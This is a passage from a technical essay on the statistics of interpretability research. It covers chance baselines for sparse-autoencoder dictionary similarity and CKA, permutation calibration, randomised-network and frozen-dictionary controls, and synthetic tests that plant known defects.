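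*Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, an early update on the method, describes best-match scores with one peak near 1 and another near 0.3, and suggests that the lower group might be dead neurons or noise. Whether 0.3 is noise depends on the dimension. With several hundred candidates or more, a score of 0.3 is about chance level in 128 dimensions but would be well above it in 512.

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026) calibrates the score against this kind of null, using a more exact formula that came within 0.03% of simulated baselines. Liu trained SAEs on the 128-dimensional activations of a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, when the two dictionaries were still no more alike than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times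 the random baseline. Stopping training when reconstruction error levelled off would have left latents that another run would not reproduce.

The multiple shows whether a score is above chance, but it is a poor measure of how far above. The small model's null is about 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times random. Liu reports 4.3 to 4.7 times random on Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions. With 16,384 latents, the null there would be about 0.13, and 4.5 times that is 0.59, which is lower than the small model's 0.73 despite the larger multiple. Rescaling each score so that chance is 0 and identity is 1 avoids this reversal, giving $(0.73-0.30)/(1-0.30) = 0.61$ for the small model and 0.53 for the illustrative Pythia case.

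Random directions are also a lenient baseline because SAE latents tend to point in directions where the activations vary. Two dictionaries with nothing else in common would therefore match better than isotropic random ones. If the effective dimension were 100 instead of 512, the chance estimate for 16,384 latents would rise from 0.19 to 0.44. Drawing random latents with the activations' covariance would give a stricter baseline, as it did for perturbations.

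A baseline of random vectors can't detect agreement that the training procedure creates. Liu found that resampling dead latents, a common way of reviving unused dictionary entries, raised the similarity between the two runs to 0.888 at epoch 10. The similarity then fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling. Liu calls this a phantom consistency and attributes it to training dynamics. One plausible cause is that resampling points the new latents at the inputs with the largest errors, which would be mostly the same in both runs.

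### Matching rules and their baselines

Best matching lets several latents share one partner, while one-to-one matching gives each latent its own partner and makes the total cosine as high as possible. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares the two rules on SAEs for Pythia-160M. Best matching gave only slightly higher averages, and both averages fell as the dictionaries grew. The chance level rises with dictionary size because a larger dictionary offers more candidates. In 768 dimensions, it goes from about 0.15 with 8,000 latents to 0.18 with 131,000. Correcting for chance would therefore make the decline a little steeper, so the artifact doesn't explain it.

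The one-to-one matching score expected by chance has no equally simple formula, but it is easy to simulate. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, reports its one-to-one score next to the score for two random Gaussian dictionaries of the same size.

The simulation has to repeat every step of the search. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) matches latents from models of hospital patients by first finding candidates whose decoder directions have a cosine above 0.7, then picking the one whose activity over time agrees best. The matched latents had an average cosine of 0.724 for both their directions and their activity over 48 time steps, but the baselines were 0.034 for directions and 0.382 for activity.

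The activity baseline is high because activation strengths are never negative, which gives even unrelated traces a positive cosine, and because the baseline repeats the search for the best trace. But it draws its candidates at random instead of by decoder similarity. For directions, it therefore omits the search that produced the real score, so 0.034 is too low a null. The 0.7 cut-off also guarantees high direction cosines for any pair selected by decoder similarity. The excess in activity, 0.724 against 0.382, is more trustworthy than the excess in direction.

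Some researchers count matches above a fixed threshold instead of averaging. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trains many SAEs and records how often each latent in one reappears in the others with a cosine of at least 0.7. A random match that close is practically impossible in 512 dimensions, but the threshold can miss real agreement. Four perpendicular latents can be rotated within the space they span so that every cosine between an old one and a new one is either 0.5 or −0.5. None of them would count as reappearing, even though both SAEs had found the same four-dimensional subspace.

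### Centred kernel alignment

Two networks can have activations of different widths, with axes that don't correspond, so nobody can take a cosine between them directly. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares them through a shared set of $n$ inputs. For each network, it subtracts the mean activation and makes an $n \times n$ table of dot products, which records how similar the network's activations are for every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, each treated as one long vector:

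$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|}, \qquad K = XX^\top,\quad L = YY^\top .$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred activations, one row per input. The score is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other.

For unrelated activations it can still be high, because of the tables' diagonals. Suppose both networks have $p$ dimensions and their activations are independent Gaussian noise. A diagonal entry is the dot product of an activation with itself, which is about $p$. The other entries scatter around zero with a typical size of $\sqrt{p}$. The $n$ diagonal entries contribute about $np^2$ to the squared length of each table, and the roughly $n^2$ others contribute $n^2p$. The diagonals always agree, and the rest cancels on average, so

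$$\text{null CKA} \approx \frac{np^2}{np^2 + n^2p} = \frac{p}{p+n} .$$

With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 inputs this is 0.80. Bringing it down to 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs.

The same diagonal can make two networks appear to converge as they get wider. Suppose the off-diagonal entries of the two tables, which describe the relations between inputs, have a cosine of 0.2 at every width. With 1,000 inputs, CKA is about 0.60 for networks with 1,024 dimensions and 0.84 for networks with 4,096.

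When activations vary unevenly across directions, the effective dimension replaces $p$. The earlier example, with an effective dimension of 25, has a null CKA of 0.02 for 1,000 inputs. Uneven variance thus raises the chance level of a cosine and lowers that of CKA, so a researcher can't calculate either one from the model's width alone.

### Debiasing and permutation

The debiased version of CKA leaves the diagonals out. It replaces the numerator, and both quantities under the square root in the denominator, with the estimator

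$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathring{K}\mathring{L}) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top\mathring{K}\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top\mathring{L}\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top\mathring{K}\mathring{L}\mathbf{1}\right],$$

where $\mathring{K}$ and $\mathring{L}$ are the tables of dot products before centring, with zeros on their diagonals. The first term multiplies matching off-diagonal entries and adds them up. The other two subtract the effect of the means, which ordinary centring can't do here without mixing the diagonal back in. For independent activations the numerator averages exactly zero, so the score can come out slightly negative.

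This correction is specific to CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose one that works for any similarity score. They shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each input's activation in one network is paired with a random input's activation in the other, and recompute the score. Each network's activations keep their own distribution, and only the correspondence disappears. After, say, 200 shuffles, the 95th percentile of the scores, with the real one included, serves as a threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is

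$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right),$$

which is zero for anything chance could easily produce and 1 for a perfect match. Suppose a wide pair of networks scores 0.85 with a threshold of 0.82, and a narrow pair scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10. The calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.33, so the order reverses.

In simulations with independent data, uncalibrated scores rose with the ratio of dimensions to samples, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. For CKA, the results closely matched those of the analytical correction. The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if they come in groups, such as several frames from one video, the shuffles have to preserve the grouping.

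Shuffling can also correct for a search over layers. Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. As with dictionaries, the maximum grows with the number of candidates. Two 24-layer networks have 576 pairs. If chance scores were independent with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest would be about 0.036 above the average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but deeper networks still get higher maximum scores by chance.

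The remedy is to repeat the search for the highest-scoring pair of layers in every shuffle, applying the same shuffle to all layers, and to compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. Gröger and colleagues showed in a simulation with up to 128 layers that calibrating each pair first and then taking the highest calibrated score doesn't work. The debiased versions of CKA they list from 2024 and 2025 don't correct for this search.

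### Are representations converging?

Gröger and colleagues applied their method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between image models and text models. More capable networks are usually also wider and deeper, so the similarity expected by chance also rises.

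Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and their captions. The ratio of dimensions to samples ran from 0.19 to 8. For isotropic activations of equal width, the null CKA would rise from 0.16 to 0.89 over that range. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. They say that the convergence in these measures largely disappears, which is fair, though some correlation remains.

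The correlation between capability and mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, a local measure, stayed near 0.85 after calibration. This overlap is the average share of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. One input is among another's neighbours by chance with probability $k/(n-1)$, which gives a null of 0.01 for $k = 10$, whatever the width. A version of CKA that is sensitive mainly to short distances showed no alignment, so the networks seem to place the same inputs near each other but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

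*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) accepts the calibration but disputes the conclusion that convergence is local. CKA is global and neighbour overlap is local, but CKA also compares numerical similarities, while neighbour overlap compares only which inputs are related. To separate these two differences, the paper uses a global measure that ignores distances. It takes each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and calculates the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. For shuffled inputs, the expected fraction is $2/n$, or 0.002 here.

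After the same calibration, this overlap also increased with capability. They then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. As they strengthened this penalty, both the local and the global trends flattened. They conclude that networks converge on relations between inputs at both scales, but much less on distances.

Two features of the measures weaken that conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. Agreement between trees is therefore partly agreement about close neighbours, which is the local convergence that Gröger and colleagues already found. The distance requirement is also very strict. At the middle setting, a 10% disagreement in length cuts a link's weight to less than 0.0001, and at the strictest setting a 0.1% disagreement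 has the same effect. Few links between separately trained networks could keep much weight, so a flat trend at these settings may only mean that the measure can no longer detect changes in agreement.

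## Running the whole analysis on randomised networks and dictionaries

Researchers can find the chance level of a cosine or a CKA score with algebra or a shuffle, but many analyses have too many steps for that. For example, a researcher might train an SAE, sample some latents, ask a language model to describe them and then score the descriptions. The researcher can still measure the chance level of the final score by running the whole analysis on something that certainly lacks what the analysis is meant to detect.

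In a well-known 2009 study, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to track the task. This kind of analysis divides the brain into thousands of small volumes and tests each one separately, so some pass by chance. With 8,000 volumes, a threshold of one in 1,000 and no correction for the number of tests, about eight would pass even in a brain with no activity.

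*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment on BERT, an early language model, with random weights. The experiment fed the model 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. At several layers, some of the main directions of variation correlated significantly (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

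These two results have different causes. As with the salmon, about one in 20 correlations would pass by luck, and according to the paper, they probably would not survive a correction. The probe's success is real, because a random BERT still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn that the vectors for "awful" and "dull" go with bad reviews. The sentiment information in the activations comes from the input.

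### Testing against a family of random networks

The paper's remedy is to repeat the analysis on $B$ randomised networks and see how many do at least as well as the trained one. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained network's score and $T_b$ is the score of random network $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

The added 1s count the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be one of $B+1$ interchangeable networks and equally likely to have any rank. If three of 100 random networks match or beat it, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, the p-value is 1/101, the lowest possible with 100 random networks.

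Three experiments, each with 100 random networks, show how this affects probing results. In the first, probes read sentiment from BERT's layers. The probes did much better than random guessing on every layer, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the probes had only 1,000 sentences and BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in later layers.

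The second experiment probed for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, and only these layers beat the random networks. The other layers also contain the information, but so do the random networks, because random layers preserve a word's identity, which is usually enough to predict its part of speech.

In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The random networks kept the model's trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. A probe could explain about 45% of the variance in location from these embeddings alone. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers did slightly better. In the final layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. This shows that the gain is reliable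 but not that it is large, because the random networks all scored nearly the same, so even a small gain spans many standard deviations.

This null also treats the 45% as background, although training produced the embeddings too. Testing whether training taught the model any geography requires randomising the embeddings as well.

Testing every layer separately raises the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. BERT has 12 layers, so the significance threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.05/12, or about 0.004, and reaching it takes at least 239 random networks rather than 100. An option that needs fewer random networks is to compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network, as Gröger and colleagues did with shuffled inputs.

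### What a random network can't rule out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an interpretability result can fail. The first is estimation error, which covers noise and statistical mistakes such as uncorrected correlations. The second is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly. The third is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between measurement and claim, as when someone takes a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes a concept.

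Random networks are useful for exposing mismatches, but they don't help with non-identifiability, which the paper considers the deepest problem. In its example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. If a researcher sets B to zero, A alone still produces the right output, and the same is true of B when A is set to zero. "The circuit is A" and "the circuit is B" are both perfect explanations, and beating a random network would not help the researcher choose between them.

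If the researcher instead forces A to 1, the output is always 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts that the output will still follow the input. Only the circuit containing both components gives the correct output in every case.

### Saliency maps and control tasks

Weight randomisation became well known as a test of saliency maps, which display an attribution method's pixel scores as an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and recomputed the maps. For some popular methods the maps hardly changed even though the classifier no longer worked, so those maps can't be explaining what the classifier learned.

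Later critics questioned how much the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the choice of task confounds the comparison. For instance, if an image shows one object on a plain background, a map may highlight the object whatever the weights are. Binder and colleagues (2023) pointed out that randomising from the last layer down leaves the earlier layers trained. Their strongly active channels stay strongly active, so a good map should stay partly the same. They also showed that uninformative, noise-like maps pass the test easily.

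*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) randomises a probe's labels and leaves the network unchanged. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Suppose a small probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 70% on the control, while a larger one scores 97% and 93%. The larger probe's success is much weaker evidence about the network, because it could have memorised most of the answers.

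Selectivity can change a conclusion about where a network stores information. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer of the language model ELMo predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second layer, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020) objected that a probe estimates how much information the activations contain, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find rather than a deliberately weaker one. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) replied that the two approaches lead to nearly the same choice of probe. Neither approach shows that the network uses the information. Showing that requires an intervention such as ablation.

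### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied weight randomisation to SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of each model. One version used the model's weights from before training. The other two replaced trained weight matrices with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, one throughout the model and the other everywhere except the embeddings and unembeddings.

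They also needed a control in which the scores should fail, so they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues mainly measured auto-interpretability, scoring 100 latents from each SAE. A language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a description of what they have in common. It then reads passages with some tokens marked and uses the description to predict whether the latent is active on those tokens. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

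The randomised models' auto-interpretability scores were close to those of the trained models, especially at the larger sizes, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures such as explained variance were also far closer between trained and random models than between either and the control. In the smallest models, auto-interpretability scores still separated trained from random fairly well. This fits Bricken and colleagues (2023), whose scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

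The null depended on how the weights were randomised. Models with noise matched to the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model at initialisation did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is due to the size of the weights, which changes during training and affects how activations grow from layer to layer. A comparison with only the initial weights would have shown a larger gap, part of it due to scale if they are right.

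### Structure that survives random weights

A random network doesn't destroy the structure of its input. Suppose each input is a sparse sum of concept directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions change, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so an SAE can still find the new directions.

Heap and colleagues also tested whether the nonlinear parts of real networks matter. They built artificial inputs from 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed them through a small random network. SAEs needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct these inputs than to reconstruct Gaussian noise. The gap was much smaller for the network's outputs, because even the outputs for Gaussian noise were fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely. A random network may therefore create some apparent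 sparsity as well as preserve it. But sparse reconstruction measures superposition only indirectly, since it would also become easier if the random network merely concentrated the variance in fewer directions. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect dominates in transformers.

The latents themselves differed between the random and trained models. Many latents from random models responded to a single token. One was active on the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. A latent in the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

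Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. The control had the highest entropy even though its latents were mostly uninterpretable, so entropy by itself does not measure abstraction. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and good descriptions.

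An earlier version of the paper had a stronger title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and drew some objections. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one reply pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, which would explain much of the similarity in scores. The thread also quotes the 2023 Anthropic paper, which found many single-token latents in a random one-layer model but found the others hard to interpret.

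The entropy results support this objection, and the current version of the paper is largely compatible with it. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture far more from trained transformers than from random ones, but claim that an average auto-interpretability score doesn't show this difference.

Reproducibility also separates the two cases. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, descriptions of latents from a random GPT-2 scored highly too, but the latents did not reappear in SAEs trained from other random starting points.

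### Freezing parts of the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the SAE. Alongside an experiment on synthetic data, they compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions are random and never change. The encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each decoder direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
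- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They argue that if standard metrics detect meaningful learned directions, a fully trained SAE should beat all three baselines by a wide margin. In their summary, they report that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

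Sparse probing here means finding the single latent that best predicts a concept, such as a person's profession. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, a researcher might transfer latent strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

The three headline figures come from more than one baseline. The table below gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. For baselines tested with two kinds of random direction, the table shows the version used in the main experiments.

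| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The probing figure of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which performs poorly at editing, and the editing figure of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is worse at probing.

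Both scores also have a baseline of about 0.5, not zero. Guessing scores 0.50 on probing, so the frozen decoder keeps about 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. On editing, a dictionary that changed nothing would fail every edit but preserve every other fact, so its average score should be near 0.5. Relative to that baseline, the frozen decoder keeps only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage.

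An accident in the experiments supports this reading of the editing score. One frozen dictionary for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, and the fully trained version scored only 0.527. The editing test barely separates a working dictionary from a useless one on that model, so a near match in editing scores means very little there.

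Some of the smaller gaps are hard to distinguish from noise. The trained SAE's probing score varied by about 0.026 across three seeds, nearly as much as its lead of 0.03 over the frozen decoder. The editing scores varied by about 0.04 to 0.05, so the soft-frozen decoder's lead of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful. Auto-interpretability scores are less noisy. Chanin estimates that a difference of 0.016 between two single runs of a similar score is enough to rule out noise. The gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is larger than that, although the two studies score latents differently.

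Korznikov and colleagues also tested the differences between fully trained SAEs and all their baselines, across two SAE designs and two models. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Some of these wins were over baselines with badly chosen random directions, which makes the trained SAEs look better than they should, but real differences are also easy to miss with three seeds per comparison. It is more accurate to say that the baselines often came close to the trained SAEs than that they matched them.

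### What the frozen decoder leaves free

Two of the three headline metrics depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. Probing doesn't use the decoder directions, so the good probing score with a frozen decoder is weak evidence about whether trained directions are meaningful. Chanin also describes sparse probing as an encoder-only metric.

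The frozen encoder is a harder test for these metrics, and it did worse on them, but about 30% of its latents still had auto-interpretability scores above 0.7. Some of these high scores are expected, because a random direction is still applied to the activations of a trained network. If passages about deadlines lie close together in activation space, a random direction that responds strongly to one of them will often respond to the others.

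### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder produced the most striking result, but it is the least random of the three baselines. Let $w$ be a latent's starting direction and $v$ a target direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The latent may move to

$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,v,$$

which has length 1 and a cosine of exactly 0.8 with its start. Its cosine with the target is 0.6. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a random cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.02, and 0.6 is nearly 29 times that.

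Korznikov and colleagues argue that such a latent can't represent a real concept. They calculate that the chance of an arbitrary target lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below $10^{-315}$. The calculation is right, but it rules out only a perfect match with the target. It doesn't limit partial matches, and partial matches can add up. If $k$ latents with perpendicular starting directions all lean towards the same target and are equally active, the cosine between their sum and the target is

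$$\frac{0.6\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{0.36\,k + 0.64}} .$$

This is 0.83 for four latents and 0.92 for ten. An SAE with 160 active latents has room for groups like these.

Their results for tighter limits show how much the SAEs gain from the remaining freedom to move away from their starting directions. The second column below gives the largest cosine a direction can reach with a target orthogonal to its starting direction. All the restricted SAEs in the table started from directions drawn uniformly from the whole space.

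| Minimum cosine with start | Largest cosine with target | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Editing performance and explained variance drop most sharply in the last step, when the directions become completely fixed. Probing performance barely responds to the limit on movement, which is expected because probing does not use the decoder. So a soft-frozen decoder's success at editing is not evidence that random directions edit well.

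Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline because, in one ordinary SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most decoder directions had barely moved. They infer that SAEs may get most of their reconstruction quality from small adjustments to random directions. This fits Liu's observation that reconstruction stops improving long before two dictionaries agree. But it also means the soft-frozen decoder is a partly trained dictionary, so if it ties with a fully trained one on some metric, that shows only that the rest of the training doesn't improve the score.

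### Replies and matched controls

Direct replies to Korznikov and colleagues are still scarce. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) uses their soft-frozen design in a test based on ablating latents. A trained dictionary beat an untrained one by a factor of 2.1 and a soft-frozen one by a factor of 1.19, the latter a small but statistically significant advantage. The paper concludes that most of the benefit of training comes from the encoder. It defends the soft-frozen baseline by arguing that the encoder trains freely, so the comparison isolates the effect of letting the decoder move. But a soft-frozen decoder can still move somewhat, so the factor of 1.19 probably understates what learned directions contribute.

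A frozen dictionary can also differ from a trained one in ways unrelated to the claim. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses SAEs with random decoders as a control. In every setting, these had more active latents than the trained SAEs but left more variance unexplained, so the paper cautions that the control has its own density and reconstruction quality. Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs the same L0, but the explained variance still ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 in the results above. Matching both L0 and explained variance is hard because random directions need more latents to reconstruct equally well.

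### What each randomisation removes and keeps

A comparison with a randomised system supports a claim only about what the randomisation removed.

| Randomisation | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each word | The link between labels and meaning | The trained network, word identity and the probe's ability to memorise |
| Random weights throughout | Everything the network learned, except the scale of its weights if the noise matches it | The architecture, word identity and the statistics of the text |
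| Random weights except embeddings | What the layers learned | Word meanings stored in the trained embeddings |
| Fresh random vector for each token | Word identity | The trained layers |
| Frozen decoder | Learned output directions | The learned encoder and the trained network's activations |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Large changes in output direction | The learned encoder, and enough movement to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a new target |
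| Frozen encoder | Learned directions for detecting concepts | Learned thresholds, the learned decoder and the trained network's activations |

The first four rows change what the SAE or probe has to work with, and the last three change the SAE. Heap and colleagues trained full SAEs on random networks, and Korznikov and colleagues trained restricted SAEs on trained networks. Neither group trained a restricted SAE on a random network. Doing so would show how high the scores can go when both kinds of learning are missing.

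Some randomisations leave a diagnostic unchanged for trivial reasons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the activations among the nulls that take little compute. A rotation mixes neurons, so it is a sensible null for claims about individual neurons, but it is useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match and get the same score.

The paper also suggests partly trained checkpoints, which show whether a reading improves as the system learns. Chanin applied this idea to SAEs, scoring four of them at 28 points during training on Gemma 2 2B. Two of the benchmarks remove selected latents and measure the effect on classifiers. When 500 latents were removed, their scores fell as training went on, so anyone relying on them would have chosen a barely trained dictionary.

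## Planting the defect to see whether the diagnostic responds

Running a diagnostic on randomised networks or shuffled data shows its reading when the defect is absent. To measure how much the reading changes when the defect is present, a researcher has to introduce the defect in known amounts.

### The procedure

The test starts with data whose correct description is known, such as vectors made by adding a few directions from a list. The researcher builds a tool that describes the data correctly, then damages it by a known amount $s$. Separately, the researcher varies each nuisance condition $n$, such as noise or the number of dimensions, then records the reading $g(s,n)$ for every combination and plots it against both. A good diagnostic changes only with $s$. For shrinkage, γ passes this test and the norm ratio fails.

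Varying defect severity $s$ and nuisance level $n$ together over a full grid exposes failures that sweeping each one separately can miss. Suppose a diagnostic returns $s(1-n)$, where both variables range from 0 to 1. With no defect, it returns 0 for every $n$, and with no nuisance, it returns exactly $s$, so it passes both separate sweeps. But at $n = 0.9$, even the most severe defect gives a reading of only 0.1.

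As a small example of a failure, suppose every activation is a sum of two perpendicular features in varying amounts, and an SAE has two latents that are always active. The planted defect tilts each latent away from its own feature by mixing in a negative amount of the other feature. Below 45 degrees of tilt, the two latents can still rebuild every sum exactly with positive strengths. The nuisance is noise in directions the SAE lacks, and it makes up either 0% or 20% of the variance.

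| Tilt | Explained variance, no noise | Explained variance, 20% noise | Cosine of each latent with its feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 20° | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 40° | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

As a test of whether latents match features, explained variance responds to the nuisance and ignores the defect.

### High explained variance with few correct features

Korznikov and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind alongside their work on frozen dictionaries. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from an average of 20 of them. They then trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first part of the dictionary also has to reconstruct the activation by itself. A feature's recovery score was its highest cosine similarity with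 any latent, which would be about 0.35 by chance.

In the uniform setting, where every feature was equally likely to be active, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

The long-tailed setting imitated the uneven frequencies of real latents. The most common features were active on about 6% of activations and the rarest on about three in a million. Explained variance was 0.71 for all four designs, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common.

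Explained variance missed the failure partly because it gives more weight to features that are active more often. Under the frequency formula Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%, so missing the rarer features worsens reconstruction very little.

In the uniform setting, which frequency can't explain, the problem is that a large dictionary can build the same vector in many ways. Among 3,200 random directions unrelated to the true features, the best match for a given activation has a cosine of about 0.35, so it accounts for 12% of the squared length. Repeatedly picking the best match for the remainder would leave $0.88^{20}$, or about 8%, after 20 latents if every step did equally well. Later steps do somewhat worse, and an ordinary SAE encoder can't search this way, but a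 dictionary with no correct directions can still easily reach 70%.

TopK's success shows that the right dictionary was learnable. But Korznikov and colleagues call its advantage an artifact of the simple setup, because frozen versions of TopK scored nearly as well as trained ones on a real model. That inference is weak because, by their own argument, those scores can't show whether an SAE has learned the right features.

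### Varying the overlap between features

The *SynthSAEBench* data are more elaborate, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. To vary one nuisance condition separately, the paper reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which forces the features to overlap more.

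More overlap lowered the explained variance of most SAEs but raised it for the Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks latents one at a time, as in the calculation above. Yet that SAE got worse at recovering the true features, so a researcher who saw only the reconstruction scores would have concluded that it was improving. Stronger correlations between features also raised explained variance in SAEs generally, while making latents slightly worse at indicating when their features were active.

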